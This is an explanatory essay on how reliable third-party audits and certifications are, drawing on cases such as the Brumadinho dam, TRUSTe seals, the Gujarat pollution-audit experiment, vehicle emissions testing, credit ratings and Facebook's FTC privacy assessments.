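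An observer may well notice an inspector who skips a ward or accepts a weak explanation. But inspectors, like hospital staff, are likely to be more careful when they know an official is watching. Without a second, separate inspection, the government will also lose its best estimate of how many deficient hospitals accreditors miss. The common standards and training would have made that estimate more meaningful, because fewer disagreements between the two inspections would have come from differences in the rules.

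### Three disasters after a favourable verdict

In the best-known cases, people died because of hazards at a site that an auditor had recently approved. These cases show several ways an audit can fail, but not how often auditors are wrong.

In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a voluntary labour standard that Western clothing brands often want their suppliers to meet. A local subcontractor had carried out the audit. SA8000 includes health and safety, so fire exits were within its scope. Many workers died because windows had bars and exits were locked or blocked. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but the auditors' task was to check whether workers could escape from a fire, however it started. The audit method was therefore at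 fault, at least. It is harder to establish whether anyone was also dishonest, and RINA has denied responsibility.

The audit of Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, failed mainly in its scope. Buyers demanded such audits, though no law required this one. In July 2011 an auditor gave the farm's packing house 96 points out of 100 and a rating of "superior". Melons from the farm then caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed 33 people. Federal investigators found pools of water on the floor and equipment that was hard to clean. The auditor had noted in the report that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant, but the scoring system did not treat this as a serious failing, and the audit did not include tests for bacteria. A more careful auditor using the same checklist might have taken off points for the equipment and still passed the farm.

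Auditors at Brumadinho in Brazil assessed the right danger and had evidence of it, but still declared the dam stable. The law required the mining company Vale to obtain regular stability declarations for its mining-waste dams. In 2018, engineers from the German company TÜV SÜD signed one for a dam that collapsed the following January, killing 270 people. The main danger was that the waste would suddenly flow like a liquid. The engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against this, where 1 means the dam is on the point of failing, and outside experts had recommended at least 1.3. In an email that investigators later obtained, one of the engineers complained of pressure from Vale to sign. Brazilian prosecutors allege that the declaration was knowingly false, while TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. If the prosecutors are right, a better method would not have helped, because the engineers'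 calculation had already shown the danger that the declaration left out.

These three cases are known only because a disaster followed the auditor's approval. Thousands of factories with SA8000 certificates have never had a fatal fire, and most dams with stability declarations are still standing. The sample of collapsed British companies also left out the survivors, but it showed how many of the failures auditors had warned about. The three disasters can't show this because they include only cases the auditor had approved.

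A researcher could test food audits by swabbing packing houses with high and low scores to see which had more listeria. For factory audits, there is evidence on how reliable the auditors' information is. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour scholar at Cornell University, examined about 40,000 factory audits from 2011 to 2017 and found that about 45% relied on false or unreliable information. For example, a factory might keep a second set of timesheets that hides overtime.

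That figure is not a miss rate, since an auditor who spots the second set of timesheets can flag the factory for it. But it does make a clean verdict on wages or working hours hard to trust, because auditors have to check these largely from the factory's own records. An auditor can check for a locked fire exit directly by trying the door, though the manager may have unlocked it before the visit.

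## Does making an audit compulsory add or remove information?

Safer workplaces were more likely to seek an OHSAS 18001 certificate, so a buyer could learn something from a supplier's decision to apply. This is a selection signal, meaning information that outsiders get from a firm's choice to be audited rather than from the auditor's findings. If the law requires every firm to be audited, outsiders can no longer see which firms would have chosen an audit.

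Clive Lennox, an accounting professor, sets out the argument in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for accountants in Singapore. Company A pays for an audit it could have avoided, and Company B does not. A lender may infer that A is more trustworthy and deserves better terms. If the law then requires B to have an audit too, and both companies get clean opinions, the lender can't tell them apart. But B's auditor might instead have reported a problem, which the lender would not have learned about under the voluntary system. A mandate therefore removes the information lenders get from a company's choice to be audited, but adds audit findings on companies that would have chosen not to have one.

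### What a mandate hides and what it adds

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 firms are sound and the rest are unsound, meaning here that they will later fail. If audits are voluntary, 80% of the sound firms and 30% of the unsound ones choose to be audited. Auditors flag 50% of the unsound firms they examine and 5% of the sound ones, whether or not the firm volunteered. These invented figures divide the firms into four groups.

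| | Sound | Unsound | Chance that a firm is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would volunteer, clean verdict | 380 | 75 | 84% |
| Would volunteer, flag | 20 | 75 | 21% |
| Would stay out, clean verdict | 95 | 175 | 35% |
| Would stay out, flag | 5 | 175 | 3% |

When audits are voluntary, the 450 firms in the last two rows are unaudited and outsiders can't tell them apart; 22% of them are sound. When audits are compulsory, outsiders see every verdict but don't know who would have volunteered. The 455 firms in the first row and the 270 in the third then look the same, so the chance that a firm with a clean verdict is sound falls from 84% to 66%.

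In this example, a firm's decision to volunteer is better news than the clean verdict itself. Before the audit, the odds that a firm is unsound are 1 to 1. Each piece of news multiplies them by its likelihood ratio:

odds after both = 1 × (30% ÷ 80%) × (50% ÷ 95%) ≈ 1 × 0.38 × 0.53 ≈ 0.20

A mandate leaves outsiders with only the second ratio. The loss is proportionally similar when few firms are unsound. If 20 firms in 1,000 were unsound, a firm with a clean verdict would have a 0.4% chance of being unsound under voluntary audits and a 1.1% chance under mandatory ones.

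The mandate's advantage is that it sorts firms that would otherwise have gone unaudited. A customer who deals only with firms that have passed an audit would turn away 120 sound firms under the voluntary system, 100 of them only because they had no audit, but just 25 under the mandate. The disadvantage is that 250 unsound firms would pass under the mandate, compared with 75 under the voluntary system.

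If we count the lack of an audit as a bad sign, the AUC is 0.81 when audits are voluntary and 0.725 when they are compulsory. But voluntary audits aren't better for everyone. A lender who wants at least an 80% chance that a borrower is sound could lend to 455 firms under voluntary audits and to none under compulsory ones. An inspector who must be 90% sure that a firm is unsound before closing it could act on all 275 flagged firms under compulsory audits, because 91% of them are unsound. The inspector couldn't close any firms under voluntary audits, because no group of firms is at least 90% unsound.

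### British companies that could drop their auditors

Britain required all private companies to have an audit from 1967 to 1994, then exempted the smallest and gradually raised the size limits for exemption. The largest change came in January 2004. A company could now go without an audit if it met two of three conditions: sales of no more than £5.6 million, assets of no more than £2.8 million, and no more than 50 employees (Dedman, Kausar and Lennox, *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*, 2013). It still had to publish its accounts, so outsiders could see whether it had kept its auditor.

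*Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) used this change to measure the selection signal. Of 5,139 small companies that had to have an audit in 2003 but could choose in 2004, 3,440 (67%) kept it that year and 1,699 (33%) dropped it. Credit ratings improved at the companies that kept the audit and fell significantly at those that dropped it.

The upgrades are more revealing than the downgrades. The companies that kept their audits had the same outside check on their accounts in both years, but outsiders could now see that these companies wanted it. Lennox and Pittman also allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. The downgrades are harder to interpret because a company that dropped its audit both sent a bad signal and lost the auditor's check on its figures.

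But a credit rating is an agency's opinion about whether a company will pay its debts, and it may be wrong. Agencies don't disclose how much weight they give to an audit, as Accountancy Age's *Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy* points out. If an agency's formula simply awards points for keeping an audit that isn't required, the upgrades show only what the agency believes about companies that volunteer. To test that belief, a researcher would have to count how many of the 3,440 companies later failed, and how many of the 1,699.

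Companies that volunteered for an audit may not have been the safer ones. Dedman and her co-authors followed 6,274 newly exempt companies until 2006. Companies were more likely to keep an audit if they were riskier, wanted to raise capital, or had owners with more reason to worry about what the managers were doing. On average, companies that kept the audit reported lower profits than those that dropped it, but had higher credit scores. Among small British companies with similar accounts in the early 2000s, audited ones were more likely to fail than unaudited ones, though many of those audits were still compulsory.

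These findings can both hold if choosing an audit showed that a firm's accounts were honest but not that its business was safe. A builder with large debts and one big customer has a strong reason to prove its figures to the bank, while a cautious family firm that never borrows may see no point in paying an auditor. A lender could then reasonably trust the builder's accounts more and still think the builder more likely to go bankrupt.

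Kausar, Shroff and White (2016), in *Real effects of the audit choice*, examined what happened after lenders and investors could see that a company had chosen an audit. These companies borrowed more, invested more and performed better, and the effects were stronger at companies that had been short of finance. Performance is closer to an actual outcome than a rating is, but a company that gets a loan and buys better machinery may improve because of the loan, even if it was no sounder than its rivals when it hired the auditor.

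García Osma and Orozco (2023), in *Voluntary Audit in Small Private Banks*, found that small American banks with voluntary audits were less likely to correct their accounts later. Corrections are a real outcome, but there may have been fewer of them because auditors prevented errors, rather than because sounder banks chose audits. Close attention from banking supervisors was also an important reason banks chose an audit, so the choice was not entirely free. None of these studies both isolates what choosing an audit signals about a firm and tests that signal against later failures.

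### When the less trustworthy volunteer

In the early 2000s, website owners could buy a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification body, and display it where visitors entered their details. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked the seal against the behaviour of about half a million popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, and Edelman sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's automated system entered a different email address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

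| | Untrustworthy | Trustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 50 | 874 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 515,309 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal, so visitors should have treated it as a mild warning. The seal was still a bad sign after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

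Edelman blames lax checks by TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's results. The changes may have improved the sites without making them better than uncertified ones, and a refusal rate doesn't show whether TRUSTe refused the right applicants. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy but didn't limit spam or advertising software, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman's comparison is therefore a harsh test of TRUSTe's own verdicts, but it is a fair test of whether visitors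 should have trusted the sites, and Edelman thinks visitors used the seal to decide that.

A stricter scheme, BBBOnLine, required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and examined applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 certified sites, or 1%, were untrustworthy. Three sites are too few to prove that the seal was a good sign, and Edelman's estimate suggests it was a bad sign for sites with forms or downloads. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

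TRUSTe's members seem to have been trustworthy at first. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's later measurements, compared with 3.4% of all 1,554 certified sites in January 2006. If visitors are slow to notice the decline, an untrustworthy site can profit from the reputation that earlier members built.

Whether a firm volunteers for an audit depends on what it expects to gain. An unsound firm stays away if the auditor is likely to catch it and tell others, or if passing would require expensive repairs. A sound firm applies if customers or lenders reward it by more than the audit costs. But if almost anyone can pass, the certificate may be worth most to an unsound firm, because its reputation without one is worse. Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme in which nobody checked members' compliance, attracted the dirtier firms in the same way.

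In that situation, voluntary audits may fail to identify sound firms even when the auditor is fairly good. Suppose we reverse the rates in the example, so that 30% of sound firms and 80% of unsound ones volunteer. With the same auditors, a volunteer with a clean verdict has only a 42% chance of being sound, lower than the 50% for a firm picked at random. A mandate would raise that chance to 66%, because it would bring in the sound firms that had stayed out.

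### Why a certifier might reveal very little

TRUSTe's verdicts may have been uninformative because it was careless or badly staffed. But Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that even a certifier that knows every seller's quality can profit most by revealing only whether that quality exceeds a minimal standard. This result applies to a monopoly certifier that chooses what to publish.

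Suppose sellers' goods are worth anything from £0 to £100 to buyers, with all values equally common. Each seller knows the value of its own goods, but buyers don't. If a certifier publishes the exact value, a seller whose goods are worth £30 will pay at most £30 for the certificate. The certifier's best fee is £50, which half of the sellers will pay, so it earns an average of £25 per seller.

Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays, and buyers assume that any seller without one has worthless goods. If all sellers buy the certificate, certified goods are worth £50 on average, and buyers will pay that much for them. Every seller will therefore pay nearly £50 for the certificate, because their goods would sell for nothing without it. The certifier earns about twice as much as before, and buyers learn nothing about which goods are better.

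Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In the example, a seller with £90 goods gets only £50 for them, so a rival certifier could offer to publish their true value. As the best sellers leave for the rival, the average value of the remaining goods falls, which gives the best of the remaining sellers a reason to leave too. Economists call this unravelling, and Asseyer and Weksler trace the argument to work by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom around 1980. If it worked perfectly, every firm except the worst would volunteer for an audit, and a mandate would add almost no information.

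It clearly did not work perfectly in Britain, where a third of companies dropped their audits at once and more followed in the next two years. An audit costs money and does little for a company that doesn't need outside finance, so a company without one may have nothing to hide.

Competition may not produce detailed verdicts either. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a public authority could make the results more informative by raising the standard. The prediction also becomes less definite when sellers can improve their goods. The certifier's best policy could then range from full disclosure to vague and partial information, according to Albano and Lizzeri (2001) in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*.

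A mandate can make the monopoly problem worse. If every firm must buy a certificate from the one approved body, and that body decides what to publish, firms will pay even if buyers ignore the result. But the law can set what auditors must test and how much detail they publish, even if neither the certifier nor the firms want this.

### Who needs the verdict

The usual economic argument for making audits compulsory is that audits are a public good. ISCA's article compares them to street lighting. One bank can use a company's audited accounts without preventing another bank from using them, and neither pays the auditor. The company may therefore decide against an audit that costs it £5,000 and brings it £3,000 in benefits, even if the audit would be worth another £10,000 to outsiders.

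Audits can be common even when they are voluntary. Dedman and her co-authors cite Chow's research on 165 American companies in 1926, before the law required listed companies to have audits. About 79% of those on the New York Stock Exchange had one, compared with 48% of those traded elsewhere. Investors in about half of the companies traded elsewhere therefore had no audit to read.

The public-good argument is weak for a small company with one bank and a few owners, because the bank and owners can demand an audit themselves and share its cost. It is stronger for charities, which may have thousands of donors who each give too little to make investigating worthwhile. Duguay (2021), in *The Economic Consequences of Financial Audit Regulation in the Charitable Sector*, concluded that audit rules for charities made information easier to obtain and affected where donations went.

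The case for a mandate is strongest when the people at risk cannot refuse to deal with an unsound firm. A lender who notices that a company has no audit can charge more interest or refuse the loan. The people who lived below the dam at Brumadinho could do neither. Inferring that a mine owner who avoids audits is probably hiding something would have helped them little unless a regulator acted on the inference. They needed an honest assessment of that dam, whether or not its owner wanted one. The selection signal matters most where outsiders can see which firms refused an audit and can penalize them for it.

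### What reluctant firms buy

So far the example has assumed that auditors are equally accurate under both systems, but a client's freedom to leave may change how its auditor behaves. *What does voluntary auditing imply for small private firms' practices?*, published by Misum, a research centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, describes a study of Sweden's 2010 decision to exempt small companies from compulsory audits. Dong, Tylaite and Wilson found that companies with voluntary audits then paid 19% less income tax relative to companies that still had to be audited, and avoided about as much tax as companies with no audit. The researchers suggest that auditors became more accommodating because clients could now do without them. If British auditors did the same in 2004, the companies that kept their audits got less assurance than before, contrary to what Lennox and Pittman assumed.

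Another Swedish study, *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?* (Alexeyeva, Frii and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence in favour of voluntary audits. It examined more than 6,000 very small companies that went bankrupt, and checked whether police suspected their directors of crimes or courts had convicted them. An auditor's resignation was more strongly associated with accounting fraud when audits were voluntary than when they were compulsory. One possible reason is that a dishonest owner who has to hire an auditor will look for one who won't object or resign. The sample contains no surviving companies, so it can't show how often auditors resigned from sound ones.

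Reluctant companies seem to buy cheaper audits. Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023), in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, found that mandates in the European Union increased the number of auditors but reduced their average pay, and that smaller audit firms with less experienced staff met the extra demand. Breuer and colleagues report that in Germany a mandate raises a company's chance of having an audit by 63 percentage points. Among audited companies, those just above the size threshold for mandatory audits were much less likely than those just below it to use a Big Four audit firm. The researchers found no significant benefits for companies or the people who deal with them.

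They measured the size, pay and experience of auditors, not the accuracy of their verdicts. But if cheaper audits are also less accurate, a clean verdict under the mandate in the worked example is weaker evidence that a firm is sound. If auditors catch only 20% of the unsound firms that would have stayed out, instead of 50%, the chance that a firm with a clean verdict is sound falls from 66% to 57%.

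A mandate doesn't completely hide firms' attitudes to being audited, because they can still choose how much to spend. In 2003, when all the companies in Lennox and Pittman's sample still had to have an audit, those that would drop it a year later paid an average of £4,270, while those that would keep it paid £5,680. The difference remained highly significant after controlling for company size and the audit firm used. Even before the law gave companies a choice, a lender could have guessed which ones wanted an audit by comparing their fees.

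## Does it matter who chooses, pays and checks the auditor?

A company that doesn't want an audit can buy a cheap one. Because it usually chooses its own auditor, it can also look for one who will overlook its faults. Whether an auditor has a reason to do so depends on what the auditor would lose by giving an honest verdict.

### The auditor's incentive

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault. Hiding it pays if:

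*q* × *V* > *p* × *C*

*V* is the profit the auditor expects from the client in future years, and *q* is how much a flag raises the chance that the client will leave. The chance that someone exposes a false clean verdict is *p*, and *C* is what exposure would cost the auditor in fines, lawsuits and lost business. If *V* is £50,000 and *q* is 40%, an honest flag costs the auditor £20,000 on average. If *p* is 2% and *C* is £500,000, a false clean verdict costs £10,000 on average. With the other values unchanged, the honest flag becomes cheaper once *p* rises above 4%.

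Some evidence suggests that *q* can be large. American auditors who exposed a client's fraud were much more likely to lose the client than auditors whose clients' frauds came out in other ways. If exposing the fraud caused the whole difference, *q* was about 35 percentage points.

The inequality describes deliberate lies, and many auditors are honest even when it costs them money. It also leaves out auditors who never look for the fault. They also save the cost of the work when they give a false clean verdict.

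### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat made yearly audits compulsory for the most polluting plants. An auditor had to visit each plant in three seasons, measure the pollutants in its air and water, and send a report to the state regulator. When Duflo and colleagues began their study, plants were paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. At a textile plant, the most common kind, a proper audit would have cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up results.

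The law already barred an audit firm from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row, which limited *V*. A firm could also lose its licence for a false report, which should have made *C* high. But officials considered the reports useless and hardly reviewed them, so *p* was close to zero.

The researchers and the regulator randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for a new four-part system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old one.

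| Change | Effect on the auditor's incentive |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | Plants could no longer dismiss their auditor, so *q* fell to about zero |
| A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit | Plants could not reward a good report through the fee, and the fee covered the cost of measuring |
| Engineers back-checked a random 20% of readings | *p* rose |
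| In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | *C* rose |

Near the end of the second year, the engineers back-checked a sample of plants under both systems. The table shows the share of readings, across all pollutants, that were over the legal limit.

| | According to auditors | According to back-checks |
|---|---|---|
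| Old system | 16% | 44% |
| New system | 33% | 39% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Auditors can't catch more violations than they report, so these figures also imply a minimum miss rate. Under the old system, auditors must have passed at least 65% of the readings that were over the limit, compared with at least 14% under the new one. The true miss rate under the new system could be well above 14%, since some of the violations auditors reported may have been false alarms.

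Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported differently under each. Over the two years, a firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one.

Some false reporting remained under the new system. Auditors still reported 39% of readings for particulates in the air as just below the limit, whereas only 14% of back-check readings fell there.

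Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. This difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. Most of them stayed over the limit, and the share of readings within it rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A pass-or-fail verdict would therefore have hidden most of the improvement.

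### Could one of the four changes have done it alone?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Both the accuracy bonus and the fear of a back-check probably had some effect of their own, though the evidence comes from two comparisons that were not randomised. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old one. Near the end of the second year, engineers began to back-check plants under the old system as well. Auditors who had recently had a back-check then became more accurate at those plants, where they had no bonus. They did not become more accurate at plants under the new system, where they had expected checks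 all along.

Each part is also likely to be weak without the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. If engineers check the work but plants still choose the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. And an auditor assigned at random but paid only 24,000 rupees still can't afford to take the measurements. For example, a government that adopts only the back-checks can't assume it will get the 80% reduction.

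Conditions also favoured the experiment. An engineer can measure smoke a second time and compare it with a clear legal limit. The regulator already punished serious violations, sometimes by cutting off a plant's electricity, so plants had reason to care about an honest report. False reporting was very common, which left a lot of room for improvement. Two years may have been too short for the engineers to start taking bribes themselves. Duflo and colleagues recognise that their results may not apply elsewhere, though they believe every market for third-party audits has the same underlying problem. For financial audits, they suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, because a new auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

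### When the client can go next door

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at prices the state fixes. Garages can't charge less to attract customers, but they can pass more cars, and a car owner's repair business may be worth over $2,000 a year to them. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase means about one in every 100 cars that would have failed passed instead. Two details suggest cheating. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. The effect also appeared in cars built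 before 2001, whose test was easier to manipulate, but not in newer ones.

Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of emissions results dropped abruptly at the legal limit, a pattern much like the cluster in Gujarat. When the state tightened its standards, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Competition seems to matter far more when the client previously had no choice. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied 15 million inspections of older vehicles in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may operate in each area. When a rival entered, the existing firm's pass rate for the combined emissions and safety inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose by about five points from 90%, which roughly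 halved the share of cars that failed. Pass rates rose most where the new firm ended a monopoly. Nearby air pollution rose by about 20%, so it is unlikely that the cars had simply become cleaner.

This would also explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers could already choose between garages. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing firms, they too found almost no effect.

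They recommend giving each area to a single firm, chosen by public tender, or assigning each driver to a station. Either brings *q* close to zero. The government tells Chilean stations what to test and what to report, so Lizzeri's warning that a monopoly certifier may reveal very little doesn't apply here.

### Opinion shopping

A company that fears a going-concern warning can look for a more lenient auditor, a practice called opinion shopping. Early research found little sign that it worked. In 1982, for instance, Chow and Rice found that American companies that changed auditors after an unfavourable opinion were no less likely to receive another unfavourable opinion than companies that kept their auditor.

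Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, pointed out that companies that keep their auditor may have been shopping for a favourable opinion too. Suppose company A has a 60% chance of a warning from its present auditor and a 50% chance from a new one, so it switches. Company B has a 50% chance from its present auditor and a 60% chance from a new one, so it stays. Both end up with a 50% chance, so a researcher who compares switchers with stayers will find no difference, even though each company has cut its risk of a warning by 10 percentage points through its choice.

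Lennox therefore estimated both probabilities for every company from the past opinions of companies like it, and found that British companies tended to choose the auditor less likely to warn. In *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*, Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024) used the same method and found the same among financially distressed American companies from 2004 to 2015. Shopping was more common among companies that moved to an audit firm outside the Big Four. In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found that companies in Spain shopped successfully by changing audit firms, but not by changing partners within a firm.

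These studies show that companies avoid warnings, but not whether the warnings would have been right. If the companies that avoid warnings are mostly sound, shopping removes false alarms and makes the remaining warnings more informative, but if they are mostly unsound, audits miss more unsound companies.

The evidence on companies that shop for a favorable audit opinion is mixed. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) looked at American companies that avoided a warning by moving to another office of the same audit firm. They tended to be at low risk of bankruptcy, they chose offices that raised few false alarms, and their later accounts were of higher quality than those of companies whose shopping had failed. But *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* found that after changing auditors, companies more often revised their accounting estimates in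 ways that raised their reported income, and those that did were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. So shopping may be fairly harmless when a company moves between offices of one firm and more damaging when managers want an auditor who will accept dubious figures.

Forcing companies to change auditors every few years would reduce *V*, because no auditor could expect to keep a client for decades. It might also make it easier for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. Desai and colleagues quote a former head of the audit firm Deloitte, who warned that companies could pass off a change they wanted as one the rules required. The American audit regulator considered requiring these changes but dropped the idea.

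### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a company or a bond is to default. Most, including S&P and Fitch, charge the companies they rate, while a smaller agency, Egan-Jones, charges investors. Researchers can therefore compare the ratings that the two kinds of agency give the same company.

Many people blame the generous ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis on the fact that issuers paid the rating agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from other debts. The staff who monitored the securities judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them, and the gap between the two groups' judgements predicted later downgrades.

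The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends payment by issuers, replies that lower-rated securities did default more often over ten years, even in the mortgage market. The ratings therefore carried information, but they could still have been inflated. If an agency moves every security up two grades, the order and the AUC stay the same, but an investor who buys only the top grade now holds much riskier securities.

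Ratings of company bonds don't clearly improve when investors pay for them instead of the companies. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that companies pay, and found that neither arrangement produced more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

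One explanation is that an investor who already holds a company's bonds may prefer a flattering rating to an accurate one (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, 2018). *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* found that Egan-Jones gave companies more optimistic and less accurate ratings when more of its clients held the companies' securities.

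According to HKUST Business Review's *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud* (2025), companies tell S&P things that they don't tell outsiders because they pay it. When the researchers added S&P's downgrades and other negative actions to a statistical model that predicted fraud from market and accounting data, the model improved significantly. Egan-Jones's ratings added very little.

It may be most useful to have both agencies paid by investors and agencies paid by the companies they rate. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones began to rate it too. But Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose and became less accurate when a third company-paid agency entered the market. In the inequality, a rival that the client can't hire or dismiss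 raises *p*, and competition for the same client raises *q*.

### Reputation, familiarity and skill

Auditors who depend on their clients' fees also have reasons to be accurate. A large audit firm has a valuable reputation and enough money to be worth suing, so its *C* is high. After Enron's collapse destroyed its auditor, the share of bankrupt American companies that had received a warning rose from 40% to 70%, according to research by Geiger and others, cited by Desai and colleagues. But auditors may also have raised more false alarms, so the rise doesn't show that their judgement improved.

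Duflo and colleagues report some evidence from a companion study that auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices even under Gujarat's old system. That was evidently not enough to keep most reports honest. An auditor's reputation suffers only if someone discovers a false verdict, and almost nobody was checking.

Working with a client for a long time can help an auditor find faults but can also make the auditor less willing to report them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied familiarity and payment in 16,795 labour and safety audits that one company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, controlling for the number of previous audits. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

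| Feature of the audit | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |
| An auditor had visited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, rather than all men | about 6% more |
| The team was mixed, rather than all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | about 2% more |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

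Who paid made much less difference than the Gujarat reforms did. Buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably had little power to replace the auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, but the study didn't test this directly.

Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors reported, but nobody rechecked the factories, so the counts can't show whether women notice more faults than men, perhaps because female workers talk to them more freely, or record minor breaches that men let pass. The effect of training is easier to interpret, since the courses taught auditors how to spot things like a falsified payroll. It also shows the limits of reforming incentives, because random assignment and back-checks give an auditor a reason to report a second set of timesheets but don't help the auditor find it.

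Knowing a site from earlier visits may help an auditor little in checking a fire exit, but an auditor who starts afresh on a bank's accounts each year could miss a great deal. Even long familiarity doesn't guarantee that an auditor will catch problems. KPMG had audited Silicon Valley Bank for decades before the bank failed.

Governments that want to let clients choose their auditors can try to compensate with heavier penalties, but these have a practical limit. If a flag would still cost the auditor £20,000 in lost business, and only one false verdict in 1,000 comes to light, the penalty would have to exceed £20 million, more than many small audit firms could pay. Barahona and colleagues doubt that Chile's government could credibly threaten anything worse than closing the station. Inspecting audit files, as the American regulator already does, raises *p* and so reduces the penalty needed.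 But an inspector who reads the file may miss false figures in it, whereas an engineer who repeats the measurement will probably catch them.

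## What have audits of technology companies' privacy, security and bias claims shown?

A software company's privacy and security are harder to measure than factory smoke, and auditors have often relied on what the company's managers told them. In this section, an unsound company is one that later suffers a data breach, or that a regulator accuses of breaking the rules the audit covered. In audits of hiring software, an unsound company is an employer whose tool favours one group of applicants over another.

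### Facebook's privacy programme

In 2011, Facebook agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, that it had misled users about who could see their data. The order required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent professional assess it every two years. The FTC said at the time that the auditor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had adequately protected users' information. Facebook hired PwC to do the assessments.

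PwC's actual task was narrower. Facebook's managers stated in writing that they had set up a privacy programme that met certain criteria, and PwC examined that statement against "Company-specific" criteria, according to its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018). Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that the programme consisted of nine management assertions, supported by 61 controls, such as background checks and training for new staff.

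Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, argues that these audits can be circular. Managers assert that their privacy programme is reasonable, and the auditor certifies it on the basis of that assertion. The accounting profession had published detailed privacy principles, but Facebook and Google, both under FTC orders, used their own checklists instead. Google's had only seven points, one of which was that the company had a written privacy programme.

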